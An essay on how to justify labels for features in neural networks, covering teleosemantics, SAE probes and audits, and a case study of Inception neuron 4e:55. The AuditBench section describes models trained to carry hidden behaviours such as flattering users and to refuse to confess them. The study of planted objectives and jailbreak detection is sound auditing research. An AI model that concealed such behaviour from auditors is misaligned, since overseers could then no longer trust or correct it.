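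Goldstein and Levinstein see less of a gap between predicting text and tracking the world, because tracking the world may be an efficient way to predict text. Some understanding of physics, for example, would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly that, for a model trained on records of Othello games, the best way to predict the next move is to learn the rules. A feature that tracks the board could therefore have a function that concerns the game, even though the training objective is defined only in terms of tokens.

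### What the frog's detector is for

A frog has cells that respond when a fly crosses its field of view, and it snaps at the fly. The same cells respond to other small, dark, moving things, and a frog will also snap at black dots moving on a screen. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the cells' activity represents. If it represents flies, the response to a dot is an error, but if it represents small, dark, moving things, the response is accurate, even though the frog gets nothing to eat.

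This is a version of the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces to Jerry Fodor. If a state represents whatever causes it, the frog's detector represents "fly or dot" and can never be wrong. Function was supposed to solve this by separating the causes a state is meant to respond to from the others. But in the ponds where frogs evolved, small, dark, moving things were mostly flies or other edible insects. Detecting flies and detecting small, dark, moving things both helped frogs survive, because they were mostly the same events.

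Neander and Millikan therefore give different answers. Neander looks at what the detector reliably responds to, so in Goldstein and Levinstein's description of her version of the case, a toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan looks at what the rest of the animal needs from the signal for snapping to be useful, so for her the signal means something like "frog food". Responding to a dot on a screen is an error on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

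Similarly, "text with court vocabulary" describes what the legal latent responds to, while "text where words like 'jurors' are likely to come next" describes when its effect on the output is useful. Court judgments usually fit both descriptions. A dictionary entry for "verdict" may fit only the first. If words like "jurors" are unlikely to follow, the latent's activation there is correct by Neander's standard but wrong by Millikan's.

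The choice between a narrow and a broad label has the same form. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask whether the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet might really be a "bridge" or "famous landmark" latent. They favour the narrow label because the latent activates most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge is present. Its weaker activations on other bridges count as small errors under the narrow label and as correct responses to less typical examples under the broad one. The activations are the same in either case, so looking at more of them can't decide between the labels. The neuron that responds to cats and cars raises a similar problem.

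Researchers can do more to settle this question than biologists can with the frog, because they can go back to the training text. They can ablate the latent in a copy of the model saved partway through training and test the model's predictions on training passages about other bridges. If the predictions get worse, the weak activations were helping on those passages at that stage, which is evidence for the broad label. If the predictions stay the same or improve, the weak activations are more likely to be a by-product. But this test can't separate two properties that always occurred together in the training text, such as being the Golden Gate Bridge and being an orange suspension bridge in San Francisco.

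Baker and colleagues describe how neuroscientists usually handle such cases. The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, responds to faces. Suppose it responded identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. We could say that it represents "face or face-like object" and is always right. If we assume that its task is to identify other people, we can say instead that it misrepresents the outlets as faces. The brain recordings alone don't justify that assumption.

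*What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) rejects history as a source of meaning. It considers a network that estimates people's age from photographs but may have learned only to detect wrinkles and long earlobes. Given a young face with painted wrinkles, the network answers "old". A teleosemanticist could call this a mistake, since the training was meant to make the network recognise age. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reply that the network correctly detected wrinkles and has no way of detecting that anything went wrong. Its training history lies outside it and causes nothing inside it now, so only an observer who knows that history could say what the network's state was supposed to indicate.

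A purpose claim is meant to explain why a network has a component, which is a question about the past. History adds nothing to an account of how the network computes its answer. Two networks with identical weights compute identical answers, even if one learned its weights and the other got them by a freak accident. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined a similar accident in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates Swampman, an exact double of Davidson. On a strict historical view, Swampman's heart has no function.

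*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what determines a state's content within a system that already uses such states, but not how a system first comes to use any. At the start of training, later layers have random weights and aren't yet organised to read any particular direction. Anyone who claims that the legal direction has a purpose should therefore specify when later layers began to use it, and not assume that it stood for law from the beginning.

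### An idle bracket counter

An invented example shows how a component's causal role, its selected function and its designers' purpose can differ. Designers trained a small language model on computer code for 100,000 steps. One of its features is active whenever the text so far contains an unclosed bracket. The designers added exercises with deeply nested brackets to the training data because they wanted the model to warn programmers about missing brackets.

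They saved the model at several points, called checkpoints. At each one, they measured how often the feature was active inside unclosed brackets and how much ablating it raised the average loss on closing brackets.

| Training step | Active inside unclosed brackets | Rise in loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.60 |
| 40,000 | 97% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 97% | 0.00 |

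At step 10,000 the model relied on the feature to make a closing bracket more likely whenever one was due. Later the model developed attention heads that look back at the opening bracket directly, and they gradually took over this role. In the final model, ablating these heads raises the loss by 1.1 whether or not the feature is ablated too, so the feature doesn't serve as a backup. It still fires on almost all the right text, and the label "unclosed bracket" would get an excellent score in a detection test.

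In the final model, the feature has no causal-role function in closing brackets, though it had one at step 10,000. Its selected function is to make closing brackets more likely when one is due, because that effect led training to build it up. The designers' purpose was to have the model warn programmers, which the feature never helped it do. If the feature also fires on a sad face typed as ":(", that is an error by the standard of its selected function, since no closing bracket is due. The error has no consequences in the final model, and an account of how that model closes brackets needn't mention the feature.

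One could object that an idle feature no longer has any function, just as a vestigial organ has lost the function it had in an animal's ancestors. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function depends on the recent selection that has kept it in place, not on what first produced it. On this view, the bracket feature lost its function between steps 40,000 and 100,000. Both accounts use the same table, but the original one explains why the feature appeared, while Godfrey-Smith's is about why it is still there. In this case, it is still there only because nothing removed it.

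Many training methods remove idle components through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step shrinks a weight by 0.01%, a weight that no longer helps falls to 37% of its value after 10,000 steps and to about 0.25% after 60,000. Our bracket feature could survive only because the invented training run had no weight decay. When training uses weight decay, a component that stays strong for a long time probably has an effect that keeps it strong, though that effect may not be the one the label describes.

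At least one real network has outgrown an early solution, but its old components disappeared. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network, studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. The network first memorised its training examples, reaching 100% accuracy on them but doing badly on new sums. It then developed a general method, and the memorising components faded away. Nanda's group found that weight decay, which they used in training, helped remove those components. A researcher who saw only the final network would not have known that the memorising components had existed or what they had been for.

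A component can also acquire a new function. Baker and colleagues mention a part of the human visual system that responds to written words. It may have evolved to represent faces and objects, since writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a region for reading. Something similar can happen when engineers train a network further on another task. For example, a feature that arose during next-token prediction may survive RLHF because it helps the model refuse harmful requests. A claim about what a component of a modern language model is for should therefore specify the stage of training.

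### What the claim needs

The final network and its dashboards can't show what a feature is for. The claim "training produced this direction because it made closing brackets more likely" needs evidence of several kinds:

- Checkpoints that show when the direction appeared and when later layers began to read it. If the direction was there before training began, training didn't produce it, though it may have kept it.
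- Ablations at those checkpoints. An ablation in the final model would have missed the bracket feature's function entirely.
- The training text on which the effect lowered the loss. If ablating the feature at step 10,000 had hurt predictions of indentation but not of closing brackets, "closes brackets" would be the wrong purpose.

Even together, these don't rule out that the feature is a by-product that happened to be useful. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without nested brackets, or with the feature's route to the closing-bracket logit blocked, and see whether the direction still develops. If it does, closing brackets can't be the whole reason for it. Retraining a small model several times is affordable, but retraining a large commercial model generally isn't, so most claims about purpose in such models will have to rely on checkpoints, where the developers have released any.

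Two technical problems affect the checkpoint evidence. First, a feature's direction can rotate during training, and training a separate SAE at each checkpoint produces dictionaries that differ for other reasons as well, so researchers need to show that they are following one feature and not a series of similar ones. Second, ablation measures the effect of removing a component, while the gradient measures the effect of changing it slightly. Suppose a component contributes *a* to a logit that should be 1, and the loss is (1 − *a*)². When *a* reaches 1, the slope is zero, so training has stopped strengthening the component, but ablating it would raise the loss from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore can't infer from a zero slope that a component is idle, or from a large ablation effect that training is still building it up.

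### Whose purpose?

All of this assumes there is a fact about what a feature is for. Carl Craver, who helped develop the account of mechanisms as entities and activities, denies that functions are simply there to be discovered. He thinks that describing a part by its function is a way of placing it in a mechanism, and that which mechanism matters depends on what the investigator wants to explain. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses a thermostat to raise a similar doubt. The bent metal strip inside has the function of measuring temperature because someone put it there to do that. If we used the thermostat for something else, the strip would seem to lose that function. The paper also raises the possibility that evolutionary function is just one function among many, with no special authority.

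Daniel Dennett went further, using the example of a vending machine that accepts American quarters. It also accepts quarter-balboas, Panamanian coins of the same size and weight. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought the same was true of animals. We interpret the frog as well designed for catching food, and in his view that interpretation is good if it helps us make sense of what the frog does. He thought there was no deeper fact about whether the frog's detector means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing".

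These views fit some of what happens with features. Someone who uses the legal latent to find leaked court documents will count its response to a parody as a false alarm, even if the response helped the model predict text. Baker and colleagues also accept that measuring what information a state carries, and in what form, does not settle researchers' disagreements about a system's task.

But an investigator's interests can determine the question without determining the answer. Anyone who asks which effect led training to build the bracket feature has to explain why ablating it at step 10,000 raised the loss on closing brackets by 0.60. Wanting the feature to be for warning programmers doesn't change that result, and a different interpretation is an equally good answer only if it predicts the results at the checkpoints equally well.

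Dennett's view is more convincing when the training record can't settle what a feature is for. If every unclosed bracket in the training text was also an unfinished function call, no checkpoint could show whether training favoured the feature for tracking brackets or for tracking function calls. Testing the final model on other text would show which of the two the feature responds to now, but not which responses were errors. The safest claim about the feature's purpose would then be only that training favoured it because it made the model more likely to predict closing brackets in unfinished function calls.

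## Judging labels by the work they are used for

On a pragmatic view, a label is good enough if it serves a stated purpose. Someone who wants to catch harmful requests may not care where a latent fits in a mechanism or why training produced it, as long as it fires on the right requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) took a similar position in a post about Google DeepMind's negative results with SAEs. They doubted that current SAEs find a model's true concepts, and weren't sure that such concepts exist, but thought an imperfect tool could still help people debug a model or detect deception. So they asked whether SAEs could already do tasks that are useful in themselves about as well as simpler methods.

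Success or failure at a task is evidence about a label only if the task uses the label, and some of the best-known tests use latents without their labels.

### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

The usual alternative to a latent is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations using examples marked as having or lacking some property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

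To build the SAE probes, Kantamneni's group took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear classifier on those latents alone, without using their labels. The five baselines included an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network. For each task, the group selected the method that did best on validation data, and checked on separate test data whether including SAE probes among the options improved the result. SAE probes did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them made the average test result slightly worse. The group had expected SAEs to help when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, but found no meaningful gain in any of these conditions.

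A weak baseline can make SAEs look better than they are. When SAE probes could use a whole text but the baselines could use only its last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets. That share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use the whole text too.

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They tested the probes on datasets and jailbreaks absent from the training examples. A linear probe was almost perfect on this new data, with an AUC above 0.99. Probes built on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse than the linear probe on the new data. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

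They urged caution partly because they had used SAE latents to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. A linear probe would presumably have learned those differences and generalised less well, so removing them favoured the probe. They also didn't claim that their result would hold for all unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even if someone had a model's true features, those features might give a classifier only a small advantage.

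Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, raised a related objection in the comments on the DeepMind post. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not win such a contest, because the contest tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. For example, harmful intent might cover fraud, stalking, weapons and dozens of other topics, each with its own accurately labelled latent. A classifier limited to five latents would miss most of these topics, while a linear probe could combine them all. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, since a close second place would have been acceptable.

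Marks thought it would be fairer to let people read the labels and decide which latents the classifier may use. Kantamneni's group had tried something close to this on three tasks where SAE probes performed poorly after a change in the text. They had a language model rank eight latents by the relevance of their labels. On two tasks, the top-ranked latent alone beat all eight together, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in text.

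One of the three tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. Someone could rely on this label to monitor English text, but not French text.

### Finding a concept nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most of the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from detection and steering, where the researcher names a concept and the method acts on it. Many other methods can do these tasks. A linear probe can use information in the activations that an SAE's reconstruction loses, and a prompt is often enough to make a model discuss a topic. In discovery, the researcher has a question and wants to know which concept answers it.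 An SAE has an advantage here because it supplies a long list of specific candidates.

Their main example is a study of news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and labelled them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

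The label doesn't have to be as accurate here as in detection, because researchers can check the hypothesis without the latent. They can have people or a language model mark which headlines express surprise, then compare readership. The comparison is unaffected if the latent misses half of those headlines, whereas a monitor that relied on the latent would miss half the cases. But this check can only rule out wrong hypotheses. If the labeller had called the latent "exclamation marks", researchers would have tested exclamation marks and might never have thought of surprise.

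Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used labels to compare the writing of different language models. They ran each response through Llama 3.3 70B and its SAE, and looked for latents that were active in a larger share of one model's responses than of the others'. They relabelled the 200 latents with the largest differences, because some existing labels were poor, and used a language model to turn the new labels into at most ten hypotheses. Another model then judged whether each response had each proposed property. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question more often than nine other leading models.

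The hypotheses from the SAE corresponded to larger differences, on average, than those from two methods that had a language model read the responses directly. For comparisons among several models, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens, while the other two used over 25 million each. However, the confirmation depends on the language model used as the judge, which could misapply "clarifies ambiguities" and confirm a difference that readers wouldn't recognise.

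### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

An audit seems well suited to discovery, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In 2025 Marks and colleagues had auditors search a model for an objective that others had planted. SAE-based methods looked strong at first, but Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a good baseline. He concluded that understanding a model's training data without interpretability was easier than he had thought.

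Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and then to avoid confessing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model with one set of tools at a time and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat alone and between 51.6% and 58.0% with the best tools, which had another model write many varied prompts for the audited model. Showing the auditor the labels of active SAE latents helped little on any type of model.

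This result doesn't show that the labels were wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce relevant evidence without helping, because the auditor used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from it. The SAE tool also used only 50 generic prompts, so a latent connected with a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may never have fired.

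The result counts against a simple reading of the proposal by Peng, Movva and colleagues, who list auditing among the promising uses. A long list of candidates helps only if something narrows it down. One study narrowed its list using headline readership, and another used differences between models' responses. AuditBench's auditor had neither, and it might have done better if shown only the latents that differed between the audited model and the original on the same prompts.

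### Making a decision open to challenge

People sometimes need labels to justify a decision. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses labelled latents to decide whether a language model wrote a text. They took latents from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, discarded those whose labels scored below 0.7 on a test of how well they predicted activations, and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

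They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of AI-written texts a detector catches with the share of the texts it flags that are AI-written. On a test set unlike the training data, their best version scored 92.2, ahead of a fully retrained Gemma model at 75.2 and a classifier based on grammar and punctuation at 72.0. On test data similar to the training data, the retrained Gemma model led by 98.0 to 91.0. The first result looks like an exception to the poor record of SAEs on known concepts, but the main comparison doesn't include a linear probe on the original Gemma's activations, the baseline that did so well in the earlier studies.

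Even when a detector is good, people will want to challenge some of the accusations based on it. When set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, this detector caught about 89% of AI texts in the same test set. At those rates, if a tenth of a university's essays were AI-written, about a third of the accused students would be innocent.

A student can use a label to challenge an accusation only if the label correctly describes what counted against the essay. To test this, Dugan and colleagues gave a language model one label at a time and asked it to rewrite a document without the property described. If the label is right, the detector's score should change by about as much as the latent had contributed. The rank correlation between the latents' contributions and the measured changes was 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. The match is inexact partly because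 the rewrites also disturbed other latents, though less than the intended one.

Many labels were still too broad. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn labels into search patterns. About half the patterns matched almost exactly the text on which their latents fired, but the rest also matched text on which the latents didn't fire.

An accurate label can also show that a latent is a poor reason to classify a text as machine-written. One latent responds to double colons after bold section headings, and it fired on 11 human peer reviews and 54,293 written by GPT-4o. That is strong statistical evidence within this collection, but it would become worthless if a conference adopted a template with such headings. Dugan and colleagues leave the choice of which latents a detector may use to the people running it.

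### Interpretation as evaluation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretations to help evaluate models as well as describe them. Two models can have the same benchmark score even though one reasons soundly and the other relies on a shortcut that will fail on new inputs. To tell them apart, an interpretation must be falsifiable, hold across runs and changes of input, and predict what will happen in untested conditions.

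Their example is a model that translates English into Spanish and has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el". In the imagined training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "refers to a doctor" and "refers to a man" fit the neuron equally well. The choice of label matters because the model is biased if it infers gender from profession, but not if it only expresses a gender already stated. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor would distinguish the labels, because the neuron should fire and the model should write "el" if the first label is right, and neither should happen if the second is.

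Researchers could also predict errors before anyone had seen them. If they found that a model's directions for profession and gender overlapped, they could write sentences in which a person's gender is not the one usually associated with their profession, and predict the model's mistakes. A successful prediction would reveal a weakness that existing benchmarks had missed.

Lee, Liu and colleagues judge that none of the four families of methods they consider meets all three standards. They rate SAEs "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction and fail them on reproducibility. The failing rating is fair for dictionaries as a whole but too harsh for individual latents, because about half the latents in one GPT-2 layer reappeared in nearly every training run.

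### When success supports a label

A critic of the pragmatic standard can point out that useful latents sometimes have false labels. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent identified Italian examples with an AUC of 0.989, although its label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. The latent's success isn't evidence for that label, because the classifier never used the label. The label would also fail if the purpose changed to searching the dictionary, because a search for "Italy" wouldn't find the latent.

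Even a correct label can mislead readers about why a latent is useful. Another latent in the same study fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. The label "punctuation" is accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the latent detects machine-written prose.

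Repeated success on new cases is evidence that a label is true when the label generates the predictions and those predictions could have failed. The labels "mentions of living rooms" and "the English phrase 'living room'" both predict that the latent will fire on English examples, so a thousand more successes in English wouldn't favour either label. Suppose the broad label gives a 90% chance of firing on a French example, and the narrow one 5%. If the latent fires, the odds shift towards the broad label by a factor of 0.90/0.05, or 18, and if it doesn't, they shift towards the narrow one by a factor of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.

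The rewriting experiments on text detectors meet this condition fairly well, because the rewriting model had to work from the label, and a badly wrong label would usually have led it to change the wrong thing. Their success supports claims about what activates those latents and how they affect the detector's decision. Claims about what the same latents do when Gemma writes text need separate evidence.

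| Purpose | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Flag a known concept | Missed cases and false alarms on ordinary and unfamiliar text, compared with a linear probe and a prompted model |
| Suggest hypotheses about text | A test of each hypothesis that doesn't use the latent, and a comparison with a language model that reads the text directly |
| Audit a model | More planted behaviours found with the labels than without them or with other tools |
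| Justify a decision | Removing the labelled property changes the decision as predicted, and the property is a fair reason for it |
| Predict failures | Predictions made in advance about cases on which rival labels disagree |

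## A worked case: the neuron for cats and cars

Inception v1 is an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e), fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the people who had made it famous, argued that its meanings are related after all, because both kinds of picture contain a V shape.

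In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that these things share some subtle feature, based on evidence from feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* later repeated the paper's list of what the neuron responds to for a wider audience.

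Cammarata proposed the new reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He had looked hundreds of times at the images that activate 4e:55. When he asked what one thing they might all show, he saw a V almost at once. A cat's pointed face has that outline, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

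Cammarata thinks people often call a neuron polysemantic because they don't yet have a good explanation of it. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point with thermodynamics. Someone who had never heard of entropy might find a component that responds when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, and conclude that it has two unrelated meanings. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate, quotes an example from Cammarata's essay. A neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on seemingly random characters in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the characters and found words containing "pr".

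But it is easy to find something in common between almost any two things (cats and cars both have a front), so the V needs testing.

### What each label predicts

The revised essay has two possible readings. Cats and cars might activate the neuron only through their outline, or whiskers and headlights might activate it too. The 2020 reading gives a third label, and four kinds of picture are enough to tell the three apart.

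| Picture | "Cats and cars" | "V shape" | "V shape, and parts of cats and cars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat (narrow, pointed face) | strong | strong | strong |
| Persian cat (round, flat face) | strong | none | weaker |
| Corner of a pool table | none | strong | weaker |
| Snail's shell | none | none | none |

There are results for the last two rows. The neuron fires on pool tables but not on a snail's shell, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. The label "cats and cars" is therefore incomplete at best. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* mentions V-shaped flames, which count against the label in the same way. The bullet train is weaker evidence against it, because the train's nose is the front of a vehicle.

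To decide between the other two labels, we would have to compare how strongly a pool table and a cat activate the neuron, or test the neuron on photographs of Persian cats. Inception v1 learned to recognise 1,000 classes of object, including Persian and Siamese cats, so photographs of both are easy to find. A better experiment would be to edit one photograph of a cat, rounding its jaw and ears but keeping the fur and whiskers, and measure how far the activation falls.

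The V label doesn't easily explain why a dobermann's face reportedly fails to activate the neuron, since dobermanns have long, wedge-shaped heads. Perhaps the V has to be wide, or point a certain way. Such a restriction is reasonable if someone states it before looking at more activations, but adding it afterwards would make the label easy to vary. Cat legs raise the same problem, since they don't always form a V. The press reports also give only individual pictures, so a fair score would need randomly chosen photographs, with people who haven't seen the activations judging which ones contain the right kind of V.

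### What the neuron affects and what drives it

The model's 1,000 classes also include pool tables and bullet trains, so ablation can test how the model uses 4e:55. If the model uses it as a general shape detector, ablating it on a photograph of a pool table should lower the "pool table" score. If later layers use it only to recognise cats and cars, that score should hardly change. In that case, "V shape" would describe what activates the neuron and "cats and cars" would describe its effect, as with the language-model feature that fires on business competition and promotes "war". The press reports mention no such ablation.

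The labels also imply different wiring. A V detector would get its input from detectors for straight lines that meet at a point, and curve detectors would inhibit it. A cat-and-car detector would get separate inputs from detectors for parts of cats and parts of cars. Inhibition by round shapes fits a V detector, but a neuron could have both kinds of input. Researchers could check by reading the weights leading into 4e:55 and then ablating the detectors that feed it. If ablating the cat-part detectors stopped the neuron firing on cats but not on cars, the two responses would have separate causes. If ablating the line detectors stopped it firing on both, the responses would have a common cause.

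*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can split some polysemantic neurons in the model's early layers into simpler parts. But finding a cat latent and a car latent in layer 4e wouldn't refute the V reading, because an SAE with a large dictionary can also split a feature that has one meaning.

*Zoom In* introduced superposition with another circuit, in which a car feature appeared to spread over several neurons that detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought this stored the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata has now examined the connections and reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He also finds that Inception v1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose, whether the object is a car, a dog or something else. These findings undermine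 the best-known example of superposition in the model, but they don't show how 4e:55 gets its input.

### Recursive generalization

Even a complete wiring diagram wouldn't explain why training gave cats and cars the same neuron. If the cause was superposition, they share it because the two features seldom interfere with each other, and cats could equally have shared a neuron with teapots.

Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one response and develops others from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, but he hadn't yet watched neurons grow during training.

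This is a historical explanation. A label for the finished neuron could list all three triggers, but it wouldn't explain why "do it yourself" is one of them. The history explains this by showing that "diy" connects "do it yourself" to "iy". It therefore answers the contrastive question of why the neuron responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" rather than to "iy" and, say, recipes.

A chain like this also differs from a shared shape, because everything that activates a V detector should contain a V, while the first and last links of a chain may have nothing in common. Neuron 4e:55 could therefore be a V detector even if it didn't grow step by step, or it could have grown that way without everything that activates it sharing a shape.

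A chain is easy to invent afterwards, so the order in which the responses appeared matters. If a neuron starts with "iy" and gains the other two responses in random order, "diy" will come before "do it yourself" half the time. One history with that order is weak evidence for the chain, but ten out of ten histories would have it by chance only about one time in a thousand.

Cammarata retrained Inception v1's original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they came to respond to related things rather than arbitrary mixtures. But a retrained network has different neurons, so this doesn't show how 4e:55 developed, which would require checkpoints from the original training run. Retraining the network repeatedly could help test whether shape brought cats and cars together. Similar pairs should keep appearing if it did, whereas neurons for cat faces should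 have different partners in each run if the pairing was arbitrary.

He also trained an improved version of the model at sizes that varied 300-fold. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one has neurons for specific cars. If networks mix unrelated things when they run short of neurons, the smaller versions should also have had more neurons that mix unrelated things, but he did not find this.

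None of this shows what 4e:55 is *for*. A response can spread because it lowers the loss, or as a by-product of some other change. Cammarata describes the least legible neurons as "overgrowing", which suggests that not every new response was useful. As with the frog's fly detector, the shape and the objects that have it mostly occurred together, here in the training images. To separate the two, researchers would have to ablate the neuron at checkpoints and test the model on cats, cars and other V-shaped objects. If ablation hurt recognition only of cats and cars, that would be evidence that training built the neuron up for them, even if it detects them by their shape.

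### Counting neurons with one main job

Cammarata claims more broadly that people can now understand most neurons in modern language models. Neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B multiply two numbers together, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Each side, called a pole, can respond to different text. In preliminary audits of the model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

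The Hindustan Times reports a second audit, of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata used modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of the same model's 307,200 neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Deciding what counts as one main job takes judgement. A pole can have small related offshoots and still pass. The figure depends on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing, and on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron fires most strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which Cammarata treats as related. The auditing tool also made mistakes. It used only the preceding text, so it missed that many of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before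 the word "boat". Counting only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, Cammarata puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures at about 97%, but these samples were small.

*I Can See Everything* points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the models and the units counted both differ. If the two poles of a neuron passed independently, a 90% pass rate for poles would mean that both passed in only 81% of neurons. A neuron that responded to cats at one pole and tax law at the other would count as two successes.

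The tests also differ. The 2023 figure covers neurons whose labels predicted their activations with a correlation above 0.7, while the audits test whether the things that activate a pole belong together. The Titanic neuron could pass the audit but fail the 2023 test if its label didn't predict its weaker activations on steam engines.

The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same model, and sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way. At the 2023 rate, eight or nine of the 500 would have passed instead of about 350. But Cammarata used better tools and a different test. Applying the 2023 test to new labels for the same 500 neurons would show how much of the rise is due to the tools.

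### Objections and a companion paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Part of this dispute is about what counts as one job. The "iy" neuron has one job if a common origin is enough, but perhaps two or three if a job must have a short description that predicts when the neuron fires. Someone who wants to use the neuron to search text needs that kind of description.

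Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. He argues that a full understanding must explain how neurons work together in circuits, and that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a list of labels doesn't show which pairs matter. Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each explanation constrains those around it and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. If he is right, progress should speed up, but that wouldn't guarantee that nothing had been missed.

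Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, answered the essay with a parable and did not accept its conclusions. *I Can See Everything* interprets him as only slightly less pessimistic about AI than before.

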